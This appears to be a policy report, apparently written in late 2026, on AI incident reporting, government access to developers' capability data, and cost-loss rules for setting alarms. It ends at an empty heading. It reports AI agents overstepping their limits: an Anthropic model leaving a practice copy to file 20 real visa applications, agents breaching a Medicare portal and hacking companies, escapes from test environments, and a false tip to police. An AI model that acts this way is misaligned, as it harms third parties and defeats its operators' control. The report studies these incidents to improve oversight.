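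### What the US government asks for

No general US federal law requires companies to report dangerous AI behaviour. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that companies must instead work through laws written for other purposes. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors. Every state also requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal data. If a model does something alarming in a test but exposes no data and costs investors nothing, the developer may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

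CIRCIA, a federal law that Congress passed in 2022, might eventually help. It will require operators of critical infrastructure to report major cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). But the rule that puts it into effect was still awaiting White House review in November 2026, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). The reports would also come mainly from victims, who may not know that an AI agent attacked them.

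Companies have often been slow to report incidents when left to decide for themselves. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

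In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to repair any harm. A few days later it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for these reports, as Hoefer describes. The demand carries political weight, and companies that want government contracts have good reason to comply. But it isn't a statute, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

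The day after Michael's appointment, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary guidance on control incidents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It lists ten practices, including limiting what agents can access, keeping evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. The last three are to coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

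Besides control incidents, the guidance defines near misses, which are events that didn't become control incidents but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Both definitions are much better suited to early warning than those in the state laws, because neither depends on how much harm the agent did.

### What the visa applications show

The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed on a real State Department website show how the definition works. The government processed none of them, and the State Department said that its systems were never compromised. We can check the case against each part of the definition:

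| Part of the definition | The visa applications |
| --- | --- |
| An AI agent acted | The model found and submitted the forms itself |
| Nobody instructed the action | Anthropic had told it to use a practice copy, and no outsider had tricked it |
| The action compromised the operator's limits | It left the practice task for a live government service |
| The action was significant | Probably, because it made 20 submissions to a government over two separate months |
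| Somebody outside was affected | Not required |

The state laws would not cover this case because nobody was hurt and the model showed no sign of causing a catastrophe. It probably isn't a serious incident under EU law either. Ordinary cybersecurity reporting rules might not cover it, since the model used a public form and didn't break into anything. The case is still useful to monitors because the model found its own way round an obstacle, and a model that did the same with a payment system could cause real losses.

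If a network filter had blocked the model just before it submitted the first form, the event would probably have been a near miss. The model would have behaved the same way, and engineers could have learned almost as much from it. They would also have learned which safeguard worked.

The guidance doesn't specify which actions are "significant". It tells companies to set their own criteria and severity scores, and leaves work on incident severity scores for the future.

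Progress on sharing incident information may be slow. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which NIST published that November with its findings, still listed information sharing as an area for future work.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the think tank GovAI proposed changes to the state and EU rules. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent incidents from independent researchers, hacked companies, government testers and the developers' own announcements, although several governments already had reporting laws. It makes seven recommendations:

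1. Make companies report near misses as well as incidents.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell which agent was responsible.
5. Specify which data frontier developers must preserve.
6. Try out legal protections for companies that report early and candidly.
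7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they carry out the plans, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation would matter most in Europe, where it would answer the argument about the research exemption. It would change less in California, because SB 53 already covers a developer's loss of control over a model, whether or not the model is on sale. The severity threshold kept the Hugging Face breach out of California's system, so lawmakers there would need to adopt the first recommendation or widen the definition of an incident to cover similar breaches.

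The RubyGems incident is a good argument for requiring agents to carry a reliable identifier and developers to keep full logs. Outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had looked for a flaw to exploit, and OpenAI couldn't confirm it. Identifiers and logs would give an investigator a better chance of settling the question. Without them, a law that requires independent investigations could produce reports full of guesses.

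OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. GovAI says the voluntary investigations found concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. A company that invites an investigator can also decide what the investigator sees. Under the third recommendation, a company couldn't refuse an investigation of a serious incident just because it expected an embarrassing result.

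### Should companies have to report near misses?

Near misses are useful for early warning because they are more common than disasters. If an AI agent tries the same trick at three companies and a filter stops it each time, officials could warn a fourth company that has no such filter. If companies reported only completed incidents, officials would have to wait for the trick to succeed.

But officials could receive far too many reports. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. If there were 1,000 in three months, officials would have received about 11 reports a day, plus any reports of near misses.

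CISA's experience with cyberattack reports suggests that the worry about excessive reporting is reasonable. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute told a congressional hearing that the agency was "deluged with information that's not helpful to them", according to GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies*. Her organisation represents banks, which would like fewer reporting duties, but officials who have to read many trivial reports may still overlook a serious one.

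Officials could avoid some of this by treating near misses differently from serious incidents. A company might have to report an escape onto a real network within 72 hours but report near misses monthly, grouped by cause. It could report 60 blocked attempts to reach the same website as one entry with a count of 60. It should also report how many hours its agents ran, so that officials could calculate a rate.

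The Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, raised other concerns at the NIST workshop. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis, and against rules under which ordinary exchanges of safety information accidentally trigger reporting duties. The second concern is a good one, since companies might stop warning each other about weaknesses if every warning could set a legal deadline. The first is less convincing because a company can send a short notice first and a fuller report later, as the EU code provides. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

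Legal exposure may be the harder problem. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which is the evidence a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an AI agent acts by itself. But Merken and Scarcella suggest that prosecutors could argue that a company had recklessly or knowingly allowed a crime. Reporting near misses adds to the exposure, because a company that had repeatedly reported the same fault would struggle to claim that it didn't foresee a later incident.

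Without some legal protection, companies have a reason to monitor their agents less, so that they find fewer incidents to report. The European Commission has said that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The facts in the report can still be used against the company, however. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. Lawmakers would have to write such a rule so that a company couldn't escape responsibility for a serious attack by reporting it first.

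The burden on smaller developers depends mainly on who has to report. If a company has 100 near misses a year and spends 20 hours investigating each one, the investigations take 2,000 hours, or roughly one full-time job. That is a tenth of the staff time at a ten-person company, but a very small share at OpenAI.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but its fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law also has a $500 million threshold that excludes small companies, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A near-miss rule could start with the same large developers and let everyone else report voluntarily on a short form.

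That would leave a gap, because a small company can run a powerful open-weight model or rent a frontier model. The federal guidance notes that its practices may also apply to companies that deploy AI agents. It would be reasonable to require these companies to report only when an agent gets into someone else's systems. A ten-person company can usually make one phone call after a break-in, even if it can't investigate every blocked attempt.

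## How can governments obtain the capability data that companies hold?

Incident reports reach officials only after something goes wrong. The earliest evidence of a dangerous capability is usually in a developer's own files, such as test scores for unreleased models and plans for the next training run. Companies have good reasons to keep these files private. A competitor could copy a training method, a thief could learn which model is worth stealing, and a worrying result could delay a launch. No general law in the United States or Britain gives the national government a right to see these files.

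### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows that an outsider can learn a lot from such files. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company from 12 August. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

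METR's estimate of a roughly doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before it, and METR put the 95% confidence interval at 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add up, Anthropic would have been improving about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help:

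1 + 20% × (1.9 − 1) = 1.18

Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say which depended on missing evidence, and list what it could and couldn't discuss.

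Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason has some merit, because publishing a faster way to build AI could worsen the race that officials are worried about. Anthropic would also lose its lead, and outsiders can't tell which concern mattered more.

Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even after reading it, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. A government with full access should therefore expect its experts to disagree, and it would benefit from having two teams read the same evidence separately.

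METR's access revealed something the public couldn't have known. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up in its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording may have been accurate, but it would have led most readers to imagine a smaller number.

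British MPs have since asked for the full report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), in a letter of the same title, replied that day for the House of Commons business committee and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne has a point, because Anthropic's reason for not publishing the evidence doesn't explain why nobody in Parliament may read it, although a committee of eleven MPs and their staff could leak it.

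UK House of Commons committees can formally order people to produce papers, but the House has not fined anyone since 1666, and Anthropic is an American company. The US Congress could issue a subpoena, as Mowshowitz recommends.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's public statements show why a company's own summary is a poor substitute for data. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more computing power and investment.

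In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. If research problems get harder every year, AI might keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Or the situation may have changed in November. The public statements don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right. A statistical agency would avoid the problem by defining "speed-up" in advance and asking every developer the same question about the same month.

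### Four older bargains

Governments have collected sensitive information from businesses and professionals for generations, usually by accepting limits on what officials can do with it. The table shows how four of these arrangements work, mostly in the United States.

| Bargain | Legal power | Limits on use | Check on accuracy | What the reporter gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidential business surveys | Some are compulsory, such as the Economic Census, but many are voluntary | Officials may use the answers only for statistics, and can go to prison for leaking them | Statisticians compare answers with tax records and earlier answers | Free figures on its industry, and no fear that regulators will see its answers |
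| Bank returns and examiners | Banks must file accounts every quarter and let examiners in | Regulators publish much of the accounts but keep examiners' findings confidential | Examiners read the bank's own files | A licence, insured deposits and access to central bank loans |
| Notifiable-disease reports | Doctors and laboratories must report listed diseases | Officials may use patients' names to control disease, and normally publish only totals | A doctor and a laboratory often report the same case | Protection from lawsuits for breaking patient confidentiality, and news of local outbreaks |
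| Aviation Safety Reporting System | None, because reporting is voluntary | NASA removes names, and the aviation regulator can't use reports to punish people, except after accidents or crimes | Analysts may phone the reporter, but they don't verify most reports | Protection from penalties for honest mistakes |

Businesses answer government surveys candidly because regulators never see their answers, but that confidentiality would also make surveys a poor way to warn of dangerous capabilities. If a developer told a statistical agency that its unreleased model could break into defended networks, the agency could include the answer in an average but couldn't warn the cybersecurity agency about that model. Surveys are better suited to less urgent questions, such as how much developers spend on computing power.

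Health officials can act on a single report, for example by phoning the patient and tracing the patient's contacts. They can also learn of each case from two sources. AI officials could similarly require both the developer and the cloud company that rents out the chips to report large training runs. If only one of them reported a run, officials would know that the other had left it out.

Banking has the strongest check on reported data, because an examiner who doubts a figure can inspect the loan files. The largest American banks each have dozens of examiners assigned to them. METR's work at Anthropic took about 27 weeks of one person's time, and Anthropic could have refused access. A bank that refused its examiners would risk losing its licence, but AI developers aren't licensed.

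The aviation reporting system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, but the warning went only to other United pilots. The regulator set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports. AI companies may likewise be more candid with a body that can't fine them, though somebody else would still need to be able to act on what they report.

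### What officials can see today

Present arrangements for AI mostly copy the work of bank examiners without their legal powers.

| Arrangement | Can officials insist on access? | Nearest older bargain | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests | No | Bank examiners, by invitation | Companies can withdraw |
| US assessments under Executive Order 14409 | No | Bank examiners, by invitation | Covers only hacking, with secret standards |
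| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | None of the four; closer to a company's annual audit | The company hires the auditor |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models on the EU market | Bank returns and inspections | Mostly leaves out purely internal tools |

Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill for access to their models. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that this access has been under threat. In a parliamentary exchange on 3 December (Reed and Elmore, *USA*, 2026), the government said that the institute was still testing the world's most capable models before deployment.

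The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of a power to require access among ten gaps in Britain's rules. It notes that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a model before release, or that a company will act if the institute judges its model less safe than the company does. A new law would have limited reach, because most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. Britain could make access a condition of selling there, but a developer could respond by launching in Britain months after it launched elsewhere.

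In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 created a classified process for assessing how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, 2026). The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access before they release such a model to "trusted partners", organisations chosen to get it early. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's two aims as faster AI innovation and better security.

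A month of early access is useful, but the criteria are narrow. A model that could help make a biological weapon might not qualify if its hacking skills were ordinary. Secrecy also limits who benefits from a warning, because a hospital can't prepare for a danger that appears only in a classified report. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, news emerged days after the order that the administration had asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's civilian AI testing body, to stop publishing its model assessments.

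The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on private auditors. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, so auditors may go a month without an agreed standard to test companies against.

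Anthropic has already gone further than an annual outside audit. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company began giving METR staff "employee-like access" in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people got company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic kept the right to require redactions, so METR's next report may have the same gaps as its last one.

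The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on general-purpose models and fine companies that refuse. But Mehta notes that tools a company builds only for its own use remain largely outside formal rules.

### What the United States lost with Executive Order 14110

For just over a year, American developers had to report to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological data was a thousand times lower. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, so officials could partly check developers' reports against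 a second source, as health officials can with reports from doctors and laboratories.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly and including training runs that a company planned to start within six months. Data on planned runs would have been a leading indicator. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule took effect.

The order provided no examiners to check what companies wrote, and few models were above the threshold at first, so in one respect the loss was smaller than it may appear. But METR's baseline for Anthropic runs from March 2024 to October 2025. If quarterly reports had begun as planned, officials would now have comparable figures for much of that period from every large American developer, and could check whether the acceleration was unique to Anthropic. Mehta points out that neither CAISI nor the Commerce Department's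 export-control bureau has the power to make companies report AI incidents.

### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would restore some of that power and add more. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None had become law by 4 December.

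Two bills differ in how officials would get evidence about a model's capabilities. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would have models evaluated but would set no binding federal safety standards, so officials could learn that a model was dangerous but have no fixed rule to judge it against. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Developers would have a strong reason to hand over evidence, because they couldn't sell the model without approval. But approval would come late for a model that a company first used internally, and might never be required for one that it didn't release.

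The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Of the three, it comes closest to bank examination and would be the best at finding early evidence, because evaluators could see a model months before anyone decided to release it. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizon kept growing at its recent pace, it would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase.

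### Trade secrets and stolen data

The simplest way for governments to protect trade secrets is to ask for less data, which lawyers call data minimisation. Officials rarely need to know how a company trained a model to know what it can do. Mehta's proposed report form covers where the company uses the model, evidence of its capabilities and the state of its security, but not the training method.

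The evidence METR found most useful was largely the evidence Anthropic considered most sensitive, so a short form might not collect what officials need to know about the speed of AI research. Officials could instead inspect the records at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions, as METR largely did. They would also need the right, which METR lacked, to show the evidence to a few cleared colleagues in government.

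Combining companies' data into an industry total protects their secrets less well when there are few companies. Suppose three developers use 50, 47 and 3 units of computing power for AI research, and an agency publishes the total, 100. The second-largest can subtract its own 47 and learn that the other two used 53 between them, which is only 6% more than its main rival's 50. Statistical agencies normally withhold totals that reveal so much. An AI agency could instead publish a less revealing fact, such as that at least one developer had crossed a danger threshold.

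Storing many companies' secrets in one place also attracts thieves. In 2016 hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and read unpublished company results, which traders used to make about $4 million. AI evaluators have been attacked too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

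On-site inspection helps here as well, because it creates no central store of data that could be stolen. An agency could also set deletion dates and leave the most dangerous details, such as working attack methods, with the company that found them. The agency would still need some records of its own to compare one year with the next.

### Misuse by the state and capture by companies

Officials may also misuse what they collect. In 1942 Congress suspended the confidentiality of American census records for the war. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury Department the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Lawmakers can later remove legal limits on how data is used, which is another reason to collect less of it.

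Giving the NSA the central role in AI assessments creates a conflict of interest, because the agency also hacks foreign networks. For years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling Microsoft. Someone stole the tool that exploited the flaw, a group published it in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it and disrupted British hospitals. If an AI model finds hundreds of such flaws during a government test, the NSA would have a similar reason to keep some of them secret. A law could require testers to report every flaw to the software's maker within a fixed time, and require an outside inspector to check that they did.

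Businesses may also worry that officials will favour a rival. *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) includes a memo on this risk. Executive Order 14409 gives no public criteria for choosing trusted partners, so early access to the best models could go to well-connected firms while smaller operators of critical infrastructure go without. The memo recommends that the standards agency NIST publish criteria.

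The memo also objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It would have federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, do the technical assessments, and leave the final decision to the NSA. These centres can't take money from the developers they would assess, but they depend on the Defense Department for funding, so they would be more independent of companies than of the government. The estimated cost is $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, which seems modest compared with the harm one serious mistake could do.

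Regulators can also grow too close to the companies they oversee, which economists call regulatory capture. Their access to company data is of little use if they then help companies misreport it. In 2008 a senior American bank regulator let IndyMac, a failing lender, count $18 million that it received in May as though it had arrived in March. This made the bank's quarterly return look healthier, and the bank collapsed in July. The regulator's agency was funded by fees from the banks it supervised.

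The first disputes of this kind have now arisen in AI. In September 2026 the MP Chi Onwurah wrote to Britain's AI minister about Matt Clifford, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what stops commercially valuable information from leaking (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Stepping aside from particular decisions would reduce the risk, but people would still know what they had read. It would be safer to bar people who handle developers' secrets from working for those developers at the same time and for a year or two afterwards.

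Evaluators who depend on a company's invitation face a milder version of the problem, because they have some reason to avoid disputes that could affect their future access. There is little sign that this has softened METR's judgments of Anthropic. METR takes no money from Anthropic and publicly disagreed with the company about its August report. A legal right to return would remove the pressure on evaluators to avoid such disputes.

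### What a safe harbour should cover

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from punishment if they meet set conditions. Under the American aviation scheme, a pilot who breaks a rule avoids a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days. The pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years. The regulator can still investigate using evidence from other sources, such as radar records.

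An AI version could protect a company that promptly reported an agent's unexpected behaviour before it caused serious harm. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about its model's false tip, so it would have met a ten-day deadline. The five-year condition would need to change, because a company that runs millions of tasks will make mistakes more often than a pilot. Lawmakers could instead remove the protection when a company reports the same fault again without having tried to fix it.

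The protection should cover the report but not the underlying facts. Victims could still sue and get the company's logs through a court, but they couldn't use the report as an admission of fault.

Officials would get more capability data from a short compulsory return on every developer's most capable model, checked by inspectors, than from voluntary reports. A safe harbour alone would not be enough, because a developer that discloses a breakthrough may simply lose its lead, whereas pilots have a personal reason to want safer flying. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, since nobody knows how many people stayed silent. Officials could still use the safe harbour for near misses. The penalty for deliberately leaving a dangerous test result out of the return should exceed the profit from an early launch.

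## What do false alarms cost, and where should an alarm be set?

Even officials with access to all of a developer's files would rarely be sure that a model was dangerous. They would have to decide how probable the danger must be before they act. Weather forecasters have studied this problem for about a century, because farmers and road crews often have to pay for protection against bad weather that may not come.

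### The cost-loss rule

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) analyzes Aesop's fable using forecasters' usual method for deciding where to set an alarm. When six villagers respond to the boy's shout, each loses an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. If they ignore him and there is a wolf, the village loses three sheep worth $200 each, or $600.

Call the cost of acting C, the loss that acting prevents L, and the probability of a wolf p. Villagers who respond pay C whether or not the wolf is there. Villagers who stay at work lose L with probability p, so on average they lose p × L. Responding is cheaper when C is less than p × L, which gives the rule:

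act when p > C ÷ L

Here C ÷ L is 60 ÷ 600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If he shouts when the chance is 11%, he will raise a false alarm about nine times in ten, but running up the hill is still the better choice.

Real cost-loss ratios are often this low. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of 2–5% for orchard owners and 12.5% for crews who grit icy roads. If forecasters put the chance of a freezing night at 10%, the orchard owner should protect the trees, but the road crew should not grit the roads.

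Most precautions prevent only part of the loss. If acting prevents a share s of it, people who act pay C and still risk the rest, so the threshold rises:

act when p > C ÷ (s × L)

Suppose a hospital could spend $50,000 on extra security staff to guard against an attack that would cost it $2 million. If the staff would prevent all the damage, the hospital should hire them when the chance of an attack is above 2.5%. If they would prevent half of it, the threshold is 5%.

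### When most alarms are false

As the BIS credit gap showed, even a good indicator is usually wrong when it signals a rare event. Acting on it can still make sense. Suppose an indicator catches 80% of events and sounds falsely in 20% of quiet months. If the event follows in 2% of months, 1,000 months look like this:

| | Event follows | No event | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | 16 | 196 | 212 |
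| No signal | 4 | 784 | 788 |

The indicator is right in 16 of the 212 months when it sounds, or about 7.5% of the time. A signal still carries information, since it raises the probability of the event from 2% to 7.5%. Silence lowers it to 0.5%. Suppose each event does 100 units of damage, and acting costs 5 units a month and prevents all of it:

| Policy over 1,000 months | Cost of acting | Damage | Total |
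| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never act | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Always act | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Act on every signal | 1,060 | 400 | 1,460 |

Acting on every signal gives the smallest total loss, even though more than nine in ten signals are false. But if acting prevented only half the damage, the 16 correctly signalled events would still do 800 units of harm. The total loss would rise to 2,260 units, and officials would do better to ignore the indicator.

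This indicator is therefore useful only when acting costs between 0.5% and 7.5% of the loss it prevents. A precaution that costs less than 0.5% is worth taking every month, with or without an alarm, and one that costs more than 7.5% needs better evidence. Richardson found a similar pattern in forecasts of heavy rain, an event that also occurred about 2% of the time. Nearly all the benefit went to people with low cost-loss ratios.

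A second indicator can supply the better evidence. Suppose it is just as accurate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first one's. Over 10,000 months there are 200 events. Both indicators signal before 128 of them (200 × 0.8 × 0.8) and in 392 quiet months (9,800 × 0.2 × 0.2), so the probability of an event when both sound is:

128 ÷ (128 + 392) = 25%

A third independent signal would raise the probability to 57%. If only one of the first two sounds, it falls back to 2%. Officials who wait for both signals miss 36% of events instead of 20%.

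These figures hold only if the errors are independent. If two hacking tests give a model the same poor tools, both will tend to underrate it, so the second test adds little information. A hacking test and a count of attacks reported by victims are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

### How central bankers weigh the two errors

Economists often write the trade-off between misses and false alarms as a loss function, a formula that scores how bad an indicator's mistakes are. Alessi and Detken (2009), in *'Real Time' Early Warning Indicators for Costly Asset Price Boom/Bust Cycles*, used one to judge 89 indicators in 18 OECD countries. They wanted to predict which booms in property and share prices would end in a serious slump. Other researchers had accepted any indicator with a noise-to-signal ratio below 1, and Alessi and Detken thought this too easy a test. Their formula is:

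loss = θ × share of events missed + (1 − θ) × false alarm rate

Theta (θ) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the official minds missing an event. An official who ignores the indicator misses every event and has no false alarms, so the loss is θ. One who treats every quarter as dangerous has a loss of 1 − θ. An indicator is useful only if using it gives a smaller loss than either approach.

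The indicator in the example above misses 20% of events and has a false alarm rate of 20%, so its loss is 0.2 whatever θ is. It is useful to an official whose θ is between 0.2 and 0.8, but an official with a θ of 0.1 should ignore it.

Alessi and Detken thought that most central bankers had a θ below 0.5, meaning they minded false alarms more than missed crises. After a crash, a central bank can cut interest rates and lend to banks in trouble. If it ends a boom on a false alarm, the public will blame it. Even a correct warning may earn it little credit, because nobody sees the crash it prevented. In January 2009, they added that the financial crisis might have changed some minds.

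A low θ can sound more careless than it is, because the formula weighs rates and not numbers of mistakes. In the 1,000-month example, missing an event costs 95 units more than acting in time, and a false alarm costs 5, so a miss is 19 times as bad. But quiet months are far more common. Weighting each cost by how often it can arise gives:

θ = (2% × 95) ÷ (2% × 95 + 98% × 5) = 0.28

An AI agency that announced a θ of 0.28 would seem to care more about false alarms than about attacks. It would be clearer if the agency published how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed event.

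### Do people stop heeding tornado warnings?

So far we have assumed that people respond to every alarm. Roulston and Smith instead assumed that fewer people respond when forecasters warn at lower probabilities. In their simplest version, half the public responds if forecasters wait until they are 50% sure, and a tenth responds if they warn at 10%. The best threshold is then about 58%, even if acting costs almost nothing. Britain's Met Office was using 60% for its early warnings of severe weather at the time.

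That result depends on how quickly people lose patience with false alarms, which Roulston and Smith said was poorly understood. American tornado warnings are a good way to study this, because about three quarters of them are false.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people, usually within a few weeks of one of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. People were less likely to have protected themselves in counties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. The study estimated that the odds of someone taking any protective action were about 18% lower where that share was ten percentage points higher.

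However, people had little idea how often the warnings were false. Nearly two thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and these ratings didn't predict who took action. It is hard to see how false alarms could make people less likely to act if they don't notice them. Only 11% of the households sampled took part, and the study covered so few counties that some other local difference could explain the result. Trainor and colleagues also urge caution about the finding.

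Lim, Liu and Egnoto, in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry-wolf effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual share of false warnings didn't predict whether people had acted on warnings. On average, respondents guessed that 39% of warnings were false, but the true figure for their counties was nearly 90%. About 44% said that a false alarm would make them more critical of future warnings, but 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. However, what people say they would do is weak evidence. False alarms were also so common in nearly all these counties that the surveys could hardly compare them with places where warnings were reliable.

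Casualty records give more reason to worry about false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornado deaths and injuries in different parts of the United States. After accounting for the strength of the storm and the length of the warning, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where more warnings had been false. Trainor and colleagues cite an increase of 29% to 40% from their study. Casualty records measure the outcome that matters, though they don't show whether the victims had ignored a warning.

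The US weather service has worked hard to reduce false alarms. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) found that over 12 years the service met its false alarm target 9 times but consistently missed its targets for detecting tornadoes and for how early it warned people. The evaluation also found that the service had no data on how the public responds to its warnings, so it can't tell whether fewer false alarms have saved lives.

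Missed events damage trust too. Nautilus, a science magazine, describes an online experiment in which people spent points on protection against extreme seasons. People who often got false alarms spent less than people with accurate forecasts. People whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, with or without a warning, because they had stopped believing forecasts of a safe season. If an AI agency cleared several models that turned out to be dangerous, companies might stop relying on its clearances and pay for protection they didn't need.

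### The 1976 swine flu campaign

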